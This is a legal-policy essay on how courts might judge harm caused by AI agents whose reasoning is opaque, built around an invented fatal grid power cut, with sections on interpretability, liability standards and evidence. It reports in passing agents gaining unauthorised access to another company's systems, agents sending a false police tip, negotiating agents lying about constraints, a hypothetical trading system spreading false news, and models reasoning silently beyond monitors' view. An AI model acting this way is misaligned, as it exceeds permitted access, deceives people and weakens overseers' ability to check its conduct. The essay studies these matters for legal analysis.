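# Whether courts can judge actions whose reasoning is beyond human comprehension

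## What it means for reasoning to be beyond a court's understanding

A court settles a dispute by working out what happened, applying a legal standard and giving reasons that a higher court can check. Courts have nearly always judged people, or companies and governments made up of people. That is starting to change with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, with little or no step-by-step human direction. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) observes that such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. Some already have. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) lists incidents from that year in which agents inside OpenAI spent several days gaining unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents from Anthropic sent a false tip to a real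 police department.

An agent's reasoning is opaque to a court when the court cannot follow the process behind the agent's act, whether because that process is secret, too technical, or beyond any human's understanding. Opacity depends on the audience as well as the process, since a calculation that a judge cannot follow may be routine for an engineer. When an act does harm and someone sues, the judge may find that nobody, including the agent's makers, can explain why the agent did it.

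How much it matters that a court can't understand the reasoning behind an action depends on what the court needs in order to decide. A court needs facts, but courts decide cases every day without knowing all of them. If a fact stays unproved, the party with the burden of proving it loses on that point. A presumption can shift this risk to the other party by requiring the court to treat the fact as proved unless that party disproves it. Much of the law of evidence concerns which party bears this risk.

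A court also needs a standard for judging the conduct. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of fault. Negligence requires a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Many crimes and some civil wrongs require intent, a state of mind such as purpose or knowledge. Finally, the court has to give reasons, so that the losing side can see why it lost and an appeal court can look for mistakes. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of this duty to defend their reasoning, though it sometimes makes the duty harder to meet. A case can therefore involve opaque reasoning in the conduct being judged, in the court's own decision, or in both.

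### An invented case

The case that follows is invented, and so are all its figures.

Suppose an AI agent controls a regional electricity grid. One winter night, demand is close to exceeding supply, so the agent sheds load, cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. It sheds 100 megawatts (MW) for 25 minutes and prevents a blackout. It cuts 60 MW from Harbour district, the most that district can shed, and 40 MW from Mill district, where 30,000 homes lose power. In one of those homes, a man who depends on a ventilator dies.

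The agent's log contains only one sentence about the choice: Mill's forecast load exceeded a limit. Investigators later find a faulty temperature sensor. Cold weather raises demand for heating, so a wrong temperature reading could have made the forecast wrong. But no engineer can reconstruct the choice, so none can say whether the sensor affected it. The man's family sues the grid's operator and the agent's developer.

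None of this requires technology from the distant future. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, lists critical national infrastructure among the settings where AI agents may work.

### Withheld, specialist, or beyond everyone

Suppose first that the developer of the grid agent has a full, readable account of the decision but refuses to hand it over. The reasoning is then understandable but secret. Courts are familiar with this problem. In criminal justice, companies sell software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some keep its workings confidential as a trade secret. The Justice Speakers Institute describes this secrecy as a structural barrier to contesting the score. The barrier is serious, but a judge can order disclosure, inspect the material privately, or penalize a refusal.

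Now suppose that the court has the account, but it consists of power-flow equations that any grid engineer can follow and the judge cannot. This situation is also ordinary. Judges without scientific training decide cases about metal fatigue, drug interactions and DNA statistics with the help of expert witnesses. Relying on experts has well-known weaknesses, above all when they disagree, but someone in the courtroom understands the matter, and lawyers can cross-examine that person.

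Neither remedy is enough in the invented case. Even if the developer opened every file and the engineers studied them for a year, no human could say why the agent took 40 MW from Mill. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, divides such systems into strong and weak black boxes. Nobody can determine how a strong black box reached a decision, which information was decisive, or even how the inputs rank in importance, even by probing it afterwards. A weak black box is also opaque, but investigators can probe it to get a loose ranking of what mattered. Bathaee calls both idealisations, and real systems lie somewhere between them. The distinction would matter a great deal to the family, because a loose ranking that put the temperature reading near the top would be evidence about the sensor, even if the rest of the process remained unexplained.

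Reasoning that no human can follow differs more in degree than in kind from what courts have handled before. They have long dealt with horses that bolt and medicines that work by an unknown mechanism. But the sort of decision involved has changed. For example, a control-room engineer used to choose which district lost power on a freezing night, and a lawyer could question that engineer afterward.

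These obstacles can also occur together. On a Lawfare podcast, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes a "double black box" in the use of AI for national security. The outer box is the secrecy around the activity, and the inner box is an AI system that can be opaque even to its creators. A company that says nobody can know why its system acted may be telling the truth, may never have looked, or may prefer that nobody else look. To find out which, a court must first deal with the secrecy.

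### Why a neural network is hard to read

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, and their opacity comes from the way they learn. Older programs followed rules that a programmer had written down, and an investigator could read the rules. A learning system arrives at its own. Bathaee gives a small example, a program that predicts how fast a person can run a mile:

Predicted mile time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

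The program, rather than the programmer, chooses A, B and C. It goes through hundreds or thousands of examples of real people and keeps adjusting the three numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the true times. A person can still understand the result. If C is two seconds, each extra year of age adds two seconds to the prediction, and a lawyer could question a witness about that.

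A neural network applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, combines many incoming numbers, giving more weight to some than to others, and passes the result to the next layer of neurons. The largest models have trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. All of them can be inspected, but no single neuron holds a distinct part of the decision, and reading a list of a trillion numbers would not reveal why Mill went dark. Bathaee compares this kind of decision-making to knowing how to ride a bicycle, a skill that the rider cannot pass on as a set of instructions.

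Reasoning is also harder to understand when a system weighs many things at once. A program that sorts cases by two measurements in effect draws a line on a sheet of paper. With three measurements, the line becomes a flat surface in a room. With 17, or 1,000, the boundary can still be described mathematically, but nobody can picture it. An agent that runs a grid would take in readings from many points.

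A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, and produces its output from them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in a human brain: they encode what the model is thinking, and people cannot easily decode them. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, writes of large language models on its home page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

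Some researchers now think this picture is too gloomy. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. Researchers had for years thought networks were tangled, because one neuron might respond both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, but Cammarata argued that they had misread this evidence. In one image-recognition model, ordinary improvements to the design made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this view as a working hypothesis, but it has some independent support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once,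 although the models store facts across many neurons together.

If this is right, it helps courts but does not yet give them what they need. Knowing what each neuron responds to would not tell the family how several million such responses combined, on one night, into a decision against one district. Meanwhile, two leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for explanations that complete. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding the mechanisms of models to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The Anthropic team made this change partly because, after several incidents of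 unwanted behaviour, it saw a growing need for forensic investigation, which often depended on what a model had been "thinking" when it acted.

Many current systems do offer something that looks like a short cut. They write out text while working towards an answer, and this text, the chain of thought, is in ordinary language that a judge can read. It may or may not reflect what drove the answer, and how to test that is a large subject of its own. The more basic trouble is that models can do more and more without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve with no written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models had managed problems worth about 6 minutes.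 (The minutes are estimates of difficulty and have nothing to do with how long the model took.)

OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) studied two rough indicators, how well models reason without writing and how far they can control what they write, and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. AISI reached a similar view from its own testing. It writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, which makes it more important to be able to work out afterwards what happened in an incident. It adds that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

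The most capable systems of late 2026 are closer to weak black boxes than to strong ones. Researchers can probe them, read parts of them and sometimes establish what influenced a particular output. But nobody can fully explain why such a system made a complicated choice, and the easiest source of partial explanations is becoming less informative.

### Human minds are closed to courts too

One reply is that courts already decide what human defendants knew or wanted without being able to read their brains. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent has never been a simple description of a person's mental state. On this account, courts infer intent from conduct, impute it from one person to another and sometimes invent it, because it serves practical ends such as allocating blame and managing risk. If so, a court can attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people or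 companies behind it, much as it holds an employer responsible for an employee's conduct.

Bathaee sees the same comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Tests of intent work on humans because lawyers can interview and cross-examine them, and because they leave behind e-mails, letters and memos. Courts also rely on rules of thumb about how people behave. For example, an American court may treat a defendant's attempt to intimidate a witness as a sign of a guilty conscience. The inference is reasonable because the judge and jury share the defendant's psychology and know roughly what fear of discovery does to a person. A judge shares no such psychology with a neural network. Bathaee suggests that understanding one may be like understanding another highly intelligent species with different senses.

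Both arguments have force, and they conflict less than they seem to. Gervais and Nay are right that courts do not need to see inside a mind, and their approach does lead to a defendant who can pay. But the inferences courts draw about people are fairly good guesses based on long experience of human beings, not just convenient fictions. When a control-room engineer cuts off a district and then deletes the log, a judge has reason to suspect a motive. If an AI agent did the same, the judge would need separate evidence of what deleting logs indicates in that kind of system.

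The threat of prison for lying also gives most witnesses some reason to answer carefully, and people who expect to be held responsible for an act have some reason to think before committing it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers possible sanctions against AI agents, such as disabling them, striking them off a register, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them, but doubts that these would deter them. Developers may not want to build in penalties that lose them business, very capable agents may be impossible to switch off, and an agent's motives may differ markedly from those of a human or a company. AI agents are also not legal persons, so the family in the invented case could not sue the agent.

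In some ways, human reasoning is harder to examine than an AI system's. People misremember, and they sincerely give wrong explanations of their own conduct. Investigators can sometimes use a saved copy of an AI system to roughly recreate a decision and test whether a different input would have changed it, whereas they cannot put an engineer back into the same winter night with a different thermometer reading.

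### The act and the reasoning behind it

Much of the difficulty depends on what the court has to judge. In some cases it only has to decide what happened, what effects the act had, and whether the act met the standard. In others it has to judge the reasoning, because the same act can be lawful or unlawful depending on why someone did it.

In financial markets, whether an order is legal can depend on why the trader placed it. A trader who places a large order and then withdraws it may have had second thoughts. But if the trader never meant to complete the order and placed it only to move the price, that is spoofing, which can be a crime. The market's records may look identical in both cases. Bathaee recounts how early lawsuits over high-speed trading programs mostly failed on similar questions of intent. In one commodities case, the court required a "conscious object of influencing prices",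 and knowing that the trades might affect the market was not enough. Those programs mostly followed fixed rules that a person had written, but when a system learns its own strategy, a court may have nowhere to look for the purpose behind its trades.

Engineers can answer many of the questions in the grid case without following the agent's reasoning. They can establish whether a blackout was coming, whether shedding 100 MW was enough to stop it, and whether the 40 MW could have come from anywhere other than Mill. They can also compare the agent's choice with what a competent human controller would have done with the same readings. But whether the agent relied on the faulty sensor and whether it considered people on ventilators are questions about its reasoning.

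The two are sometimes hard to separate, because an act can be as obscure as the reasoning behind it. Kolt discusses a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier in which somebody gives an AI system all the world's financial data and laws, and tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects that some of the resulting manoeuvres would be beyond human comprehension, so nobody would notice them. No victim would come forward and no case would begin. By comparison, a court can easily recognise that it should look into thirty thousand dark homes and a death.

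How much the missing explanation hurts the family therefore depends on how it frames its claim. A claim that the operator must pay for deaths caused by deliberate power cuts, whatever the reason for them, hardly depends on the agent's reasoning. If the family instead alleges that the operator neglected a sensor and that the bad reading led the agent to choose Mill for the cut, it has to prove how the reading affected a decision that no engineer can reconstruct.

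## Choosing the defendant and the legal standard

The family's lawyers must decide whom to sue and what kind of claim to bring before anyone opens the grid agent's files. The legal standards differ in how much a court must know about the agent's reasoning. The table compares five of them in outline, since the details vary by country.

| Legal standard | What the claimant must show about the reasoning | What can replace that proof |
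|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | Nothing needs replacing: the harm and its link to the defendant's activity are enough |
| Product defect | Nothing about the particular decision, but the design must have been unreasonably dangerous | A safer design that was available; in the EU, certain presumptions |
| Negligence | That somebody took too little care, which may or may not involve the agent's reasoning | What a competent person or system would have done; how people tested, limited and supervised the agent |
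| Intent-based wrongs | The purpose or knowledge behind the act | Inferences from conduct; what the people behind the system knew; tests of what the system would otherwise have done |
| Review of official decisions | That the decision-maker relied on an unlawful ground or ignored a relevant one | The official's own recorded reasons; if there are none, the court may set the decision aside |

### Who answers for the agent's act

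The invented case has four possible defendants: the developer that trained and sold the agent, the operator that put it in charge of the grid, the control-room staff who used it, and the agent itself. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that AI systems do not inflict harm by themselves; human conduct leads to the harm through them. For Kim, the main difficulty is that so many people contribute to the harm. One company may have trained the grid agent, another may have made the temperature sensor, and a third may have set the limit on Mill's forecast load.

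*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the Texas Law Review, explains that a jury can divide fault among several defendants by percentage, and that in some places the victim can then collect the whole sum from any one of them. That defendant has to recover the other defendants' shares from them. In those places, the family would not have to wait while the companies argued about how much each owed.

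The operator is the most natural defendant. Gervais and Nay compare it to an employer and add that it takes on more risk when it gives the agent more discretion. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, also wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise a company could replace its staff with cheaper software and also escape liability for the software's mistakes. In 2024, Air Canada tried to avoid liability for a discount its chatbot had promised a customer by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal sided with the customer.

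The comparison with employees is imperfect because an employer is liable for a wrong the employee committed, and a system that is not a legal person cannot commit a legal wrong. A court that attributes the system's act to the operator may therefore still have to decide whether the act was wrongful.

Some cases can be decided almost entirely by establishing who is responsible for a system's output. Google's search engine had answered a query about a Munich publisher with an AI-written summary that began with "yes" and associated the publisher with scams, subscription traps and companies it had no connection with. The publisher and a subsidiary sued. Google replied that it was only displaying other people's information and that, as with ordinary search results, it had to act only once someone alerted it to an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected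 this defence. It found that the system had composed a new text with its own structure, and that some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Because Google had chosen to offer the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, the court held that the statements were Google's own.

The court did not need to know why the system had confused the companies. It compared the summary with the linked pages, which any reader could have done. It also noted that the publishers could not sue the people who wrote those pages, because the pages did not contain the claims. A narrower rule for Google would therefore have left a gap in the publishers' protection. The same reasoning would help the family, because the operator put the agent in charge and no outsider chose Mill.

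It would not get them compensation, however. The Munich court issued an interim injunction, an order to stop repeating the statements. Unlike most German claims for damages, a claim for such an order does not require fault. The law may also change on appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to challenge the decision. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as moving in the same direction under different statutes, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice can now hear an appeal in the Hamm case.

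The family cannot sue the agent itself, but a legislature could change that. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have legal personality, as companies do. Some people favour legal personality for AI systems because it would provide somebody to hold liable when a system acts in ways that neither its maker nor its owner could predict. Others argue that once a system reasons and converses like a human being, it would be unjust to refuse it the corresponding status.

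Chesterman rejects both arguments for now. People make a company's decisions, whereas an AI system's maker could use the system's legal personality to avoid responsibility. If a driverless car were a legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. Fluent conversation is also not evidence that a machine experiences anything or feels bound by a duty. Chesterman concludes that most states could grant AI systems legal personality but none has to, and that all should refrain for now. Kim recounts that the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider a legal status for robots, but decided in 2020 that this was unnecessary because harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system.

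A supporter of personality could answer that the law might require every AI person to carry insurance, but the insurance would pay the family just as well if the operator held the policy. Personality would not make the AI's reasoning any clearer either. If the claim required intent, the court would still have to find out what the AI had known or wanted.

Some of the danger exists even without a new kind of legal person. According to Gervais and Nay, the law of several American states already lets AI systems run limited liability companies. A developer could put the grid agent into a company with no assets and get much of the protection that worries Chesterman, although courts sometimes hold owners liable when they use a company for fraud or injustice.

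### Claims that do not depend on fault

Strict liability would be the easiest claim for the family to prove, because the agent's reasons for choosing Mill would not matter. It would be harder to persuade a court that the rule applies. The law reserves strict liability for certain activities, such as those that are abnormally dangerous even when done carefully, and running an electricity grid might not qualify.

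Bathaee opposes extending strict liability to opaque AI. Strict liability is partly meant to make businesses take precautions and buy enough insurance, and Bathaee argues that they can do neither if they cannot predict what their systems will do. Bathaee also argues that large companies might survive an occasional ruinous claim, but small ones would stay out of the market. The worry about small companies is reasonable, but the argument about precautions is weaker, because American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities even on people who have taken the utmost care. An operator can also reduce the harm without predicting each decision. It could give batteries to customers who depend on medical equipment, bar the agent from cutting power to their streets, or go back to using engineers.

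The family would have to show a little more to win a claim for a defective product. In American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. The family might propose an agent that checks each temperature reading against those of neighbouring sensors before acting on it. Engineers could say whether such a design was practical without knowing how the agent reasoned that night.

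American courts long treated software as information or a service, so the developer might argue that it is not a product. Gervais and Nay describe how courts are changing their approach by looking at how a system behaves and what its makers designed it to do. In 2025, for example, a federal court in Florida allowed a claim over a chatbot's design to go ahead after the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to it.

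The family would still have to show that the defect caused the death. If the faulty reading had no effect on the agent's choice, a better way of checking readings would not have prevented the death. European Union product law lets courts presume this link in some technically complex cases, but elsewhere the family may have to prove it.

### Bathaee's argument against intent and foreseeability

Claims that require intent are much harder to win. Bathaee argues that they will almost always fail when the AI is opaque, because the state of mind the claimant has to prove may not exist in anyone.

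The argument starts from the premise that a computer program has no intentions, so a court must look for the intentions of the person who made or used it. When people write a program's rules themselves, the rules can show what they wanted. Michael Coscia was the first person convicted in an American court of spoofing with high-speed trading software. The software's programmer, whose evidence was central, testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy".

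A learning system can manipulate a market without containing an instruction to do so. Bathaee imagines a share-trading system whose only goal is profit and which has access to a Twitter account. It learns to repost news, some of it false, before and after its trades, and to place orders that it quickly withdraws. A share price collapses and the system makes money. When investors sue, the maker truthfully says that the reposting was a complete surprise. The maker may have been careless not to forbid it, but that does not mean it intended to manipulate the market.

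In other areas of law, the outcome depends on the reasons for an act. A company that dominates its market may usually drop a feature from its software because it performs badly, but not just to hurt a competitor that relies on it. If an AI system picks the features to drop, the company can say that the system chose them for poor performance, and nobody can check whether that is true.

A claimant sometimes needs evidence of intent to start a case. Suppose a judge follows the recommendations of a sentencing system that was trained on racially biased sentences. The system may use a defendant's postcode as a proxy for race. Under the American constitution, a claimant challenging a law or policy that is neutral on its face must prove discriminatory intent as well as unequal results, and the judge has no such intent. A rough ranking of the system's inputs by importance might not help, because a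 postcode can decide one case and make no difference to the next.

Bathaee extends the argument to negligence. A careless defendant normally has to pay only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Bathaee reasons that if even the maker of an AI system cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person could not have either.

This last step is too quick, because harm can be foreseeable even when the way it happens is not. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* discusses an American case, *Derdiarian v. Felix*, in which a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected construction site. The car hit a worker, who was badly burned by boiling-hot liquid. The contractor could hardly have predicted this sequence, but the court held that the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated".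 It was enough that a car might come through a weak barrier and hurt somebody. Similarly, the operator did not have to foresee that a bad temperature reading might lead its agent to Mill. Anyone who cuts power to 30,000 homes can foresee that some of the people in them may depend on medical equipment.

In a more unusual case, a system could still cause an unforeseeable kind of harm, one that nobody had associated with its task, but opaque reasoning alone does not make a harm unforeseeable.

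### Finding intent without reading a mind

The rest of Bathaee's argument needs a different answer. Gervais and Nay think that legal intent was never simply a fact about someone's mind, and they give examples of how little evidence of a mental state courts sometimes need. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American court enforced the sale of a farm because the owner's conduct had looked serious to the buyer, even though the owner insisted that he had signed as a joke. Courts have also convicted companies, which have no minds, by adding together what different employees knew.

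Under this approach, a judge would look for conduct that suggests purpose in a person, such as sticking to a goal and changing methods when something gets in the way. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave like this. In the first, an agent had to build a working server in a test environment with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never swapped its goal for an easier one. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and other constraints to get better terms, although their instructions had not mentioned such tactics.

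The experiments need repeating, partly because Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran them with little human guidance. If the results are right, they show that an agent's conduct can look purposeful. But in the server experiment, the researchers had supplied the purpose. If the grid agent pursued its goal of keeping the grid running just as persistently, that would not suggest that it wanted to harm anyone in Mill.

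The negotiation experiment may be more useful to a court, because a company that knows about such results and still sends an agent to negotiate cannot easily claim to be surprised when the agent lies. In criminal cases, Gervais and Nay would therefore look at the decision to deploy the system. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning of a risk as if they had known about it. This approach would catch some of the developers whom Bathaee expects to escape liability, but not all of them, because some offences require the defendant to have wanted the result.

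In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as agents that create risks of harm but lack intentions. They say the law can either ascribe intentions to such agents or apply an objective standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Under an objective standard, a court would compare the conduct with what was reasonable, without looking for intent in the machine, and hold the people behind the system responsible for any shortfall. Gervais and Nay cite the article as an example of the view, which they consider mistaken, that AI systems cannot have intentions. In practice the two sides are close, since both want courts to judge what the system did and hold a person or company liable.

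An objective standard works well for compensation but less well where intent makes the act wrong. In a spoofing case, a court that asked only whether the pattern of orders was reasonable would be replacing the existing trading rule with a new one. The new rule might be good, but a legislature or regulator would ordinarily have to make it.

Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) tries to keep the idea of intent and define it in a way that people can test. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it acts to bring that outcome about, and people can check this by finding out what it would have done if the act had not served the outcome. Suppose a trading system places large orders and then withdraws them. Investigators could put it into a simulated market where large orders do not move the price. If it stops, it was probably trying to move the price. If it continues,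 there may be another explanation.

The test gives a fairly clear answer about intent in the grid case. The man's death did nothing to balance supply and demand. If the agent would have cut off Mill even with nobody there on a ventilator, it did not intend the death, though it did intend the power cut as a means of preventing a blackout. It may still have known that somebody would probably die. Some offences treat near-certain knowledge of a result as equivalent to intending it, and to establish such knowledge, a court would need evidence of what information the agent had and how it used it.

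The test can mislead when applied to systems that learn. Bathaee points out that a trading network may be copying a pattern in old data, in which prices rose after traders placed orders and withdrew them. Such a network might keep placing and withdrawing orders in a simulated market where doing so no longer moved prices. The test would then suggest that the network did not intend to move prices, even though it had learned the behavior only because it used to move them. To detect this, investigators would have to retrain the system on different data, which is far more work than rerunning it.

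Even a clear result describes only the system. The prosecutor must still show that a person is guilty, and a trader whose software learned to manipulate the market may not have known it was doing so.

### What the programmer knew

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. In April 2017 a technical failure at Quoine left the exchange short of orders. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when the software lacked market data. The exchange automatically matched that offer with customers whose positions it was closing, and B2C2 sold ether at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

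Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But two computer programs had made the trades, with no human involved at the time, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmer. It asked whether, when writing the software or at any time up to the trades, the programmer had known that only someone who was mistaken would accept the offer, and had meant to take advantage of this. It found that the programmer had not, because the fallback price was mainly meant to protect B2C2 and the programmer had not expected the exchange to fail in that way. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

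The approach probably suited the facts because B2C2's programmer had chosen the 10-bitcoin price and could explain the choice to the court. The trial judge stressed that the software was deterministic, meaning that it always did the same thing when given the same input, and left systems with something closer to a mind of their own for a later case. But engineers can make a neural network deterministic too, by fixing its settings, and nobody would understand it any better. The grid agent differs from B2C2's software because nobody chose a rule that led it to take 40 MW from Mill.

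Part of the Singapore approach still works despite this difference. Because the majority counted knowledge acquired after the software was written, a court could ask what the people responsible for a learning system had found out from tests, complaints and earlier incidents. If the grid's operator had noticed that its agent kept cutting off Mill in cold weather and had done nothing, the court could consider that knowledge. If the operator had noticed nothing, asking what the programmer knew would quickly produce a misleading answer. The less a company looked into its own system, the more innocent it would seem, unless the court treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

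Mance's question would work better for learning systems, since it concerns what a reasonable person would have thought of the trades and does not require anyone to have understood the software. The drawback is that a court applying it can undo a bargain that no one on the winning side knew was unfair when the software made it.

### Negligence: judging the act or the decision to deploy

Negligence is probably the family's most practical fault-based claim. It can take two forms, each requiring the court to judge something different.

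The family could argue that the agent's choice of Mill fell below a proper standard. Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) argues that when an AI system does work that people used to do, courts should judge its conduct much as they judge a person's, by asking whether a reasonable person would have done the same. As the systems become safer than people, their performance could become the standard, even for human defendants. Abbott's approach would close the gap in the comparison with employees, because a court could find the agent's act substandard and make the operator pay without finding that the agent had committed a wrong.

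In the grid case, the court would hear from experienced controllers. They might say that with Harbour already at its limit, anyone would have taken the remaining 40 MW from Mill. They might instead say that a competent controller would have noticed that Mill's temperature reading did not match those nearby, or would have checked for customers on ventilators and spread the cut over several districts.

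A human standard may be too lenient for a machine that reacts in seconds, since a human controller might have needed ten minutes to decide, and the whole region could have lost power by then. It may also be too harsh, because a system that makes far fewer mistakes than people overall can still make one that no person would make, and a jury will find that mistake especially hard to excuse. Comparing the agent with other grid agents avoids both problems, but if every agent on the market learned from similar data, they might all have cut off Mill, and a shared fault would then count as reasonable conduct.

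Alternatively, the family could argue that the operator was careless in how it used the agent. The court would then ask whether the operator tested the agent in freezing weather, maintained the sensors, gave the agent a list of customers on medical equipment and let an engineer overrule it. These are human decisions, and they leave evidence that courts are used to, such as budgets, minutes, e-mails and witnesses.

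*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* sets out a well-known formula for deciding such questions, which comes from the American judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose, with figures that are again invented, that a second temperature sensor for Mill would cost £10,000 a year. Without it, there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of a wrongful power cut that does £10 million of harm. The expected harm is £20,000 a year, twice the cost of the sensor, so it was negligent not to install one. If the chance were 1 in 2,000, the expected harm would be only £5,000, and the operator could reasonably have done without it. The calculation requires an estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, which testing may provide, and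 no account of how it thinks.

Bathaee's own proposal is close to this second form of negligence. When an AI system only assists a human decision-maker, he would focus on what that person intended or could have foreseen. When it acts alone, he would make liability easier to establish and give more weight to poor design, weak constraints and inadequate monitoring. This is sensible for compensation, but for crimes of intent it amounts to replacing the offence with a less demanding one.

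An operator can test an agent thoroughly and supervise it well, and the agent may still make a terrible choice. If the court judged only the decision to deploy the agent, the family would lose such a case, but it might win under a reasonable-robot standard. It therefore makes sense for the family to argue both, though it would have to prove causation under either.

### What compensation leaves undecided

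Strict liability avoids nearly all these difficulties, and it may be the best policy for many accidents caused by AI agents. But holding an operator strictly liable for a power cut does not establish that the power cut was wrong. The operator would have to pay whatever the reason for it, even if it was the best available choice and saved hundreds of lives in the rest of the region.

Some cases require a court to decide why the agent acted as it did. Suppose that most people in Mill belonged to an ethnic minority, and that the agent had learned from years of human decisions to cut off power to such districts first. Under strict liability, the residents would receive the same compensation whether or not this was true. Where the law also forbids practices that put one group at a disadvantage without justification, they could challenge the effect of the agent's choices using figures on who had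 lost power and how often. But to rule that the agent had chosen them because of their ethnicity, a court would have to reach a conclusion about the agent's reasoning.

The same problem arises when courts review official decisions. If the operator were a public authority, a resident could ask a court to decide whether it had chosen Mill lawfully. Judges in such cases usually ask whether the authority considered what it had to consider and ignored what it had to ignore, not whether they would have made the same choice. The agent's one-sentence log does not show whether it considered people on ventilators. The authority could defend a written policy that its officials had adopted for the agent, provided that the agent had followed it. Otherwise the court could declare the decision unlawful for lack of an adequate reason. This would put pressure on the authority to keep better records, but it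 would not settle whether the choice itself was proper.

Criminal courts have the least room for substitutes. A conviction carries blame as well as a penalty, and for serious offences the blame usually depends on what the defendant intended, knew or chose to risk. Legislatures can make it an offence to deploy dangerous systems without proper safeguards, as Gervais and Nay suggest, and prosecutors could prove that offence from the conduct of the people involved. But if somebody is charged with using the grid agent to harm Mill on purpose, the court has to acquit unless the prosecution proves that purpose, and evidence that the operator ought to pay for the harm does not prove it.

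## Getting the records and proving what caused the harm

Unless the law makes the operator pay for every deliberate power cut, the family has to show that somebody's failing caused the death, and most of the evidence is on other people's computers. The operator has the sensor readings and the agent's log. The developer has the model, and the company that made the sensor may have calibration records. Much of this will soon be lost, because companies overwrite old logs to save space and developers retire old versions of their models. The family's lawyers should ask for a preservation order at once, before they know which records will matter. In the grid case, the order should cover at least the following.

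| Record | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The agent's parameters, settings and standing instructions on the night | Investigators test a different system, and either side can dismiss the result |
| Inputs | Every reading, forecast and message the agent received, plus anything it had stored from earlier | Nobody can reconstruct the situation, or change one reading in it |
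| Logs | Times, actions, any text the agent wrote, any human intervention | The order of events is guesswork, and an engineer's mistake may look like the agent's |
| Random seeds | The numbers that started the agent's random choices | Investigators can estimate how often the agent would cut off Mill but cannot replay the actual run |
| Tool calls | The agent's requests to other programs and their replies | A fault in a forecasting program looks like a fault in the agent |
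| Test results | What the developer and operator saw before the agent went live | The family struggles to show that anyone could have known of the weakness |
| Earlier incidents | Similar errors, near misses and complaints | The power cut looks like a freak event |

Keeping a copy of the model is inexpensive. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The developer could more reasonably object that a competitor could steal the copy. A court can address this by leaving the copy with the developer and having a neutral expert supervise the tests.

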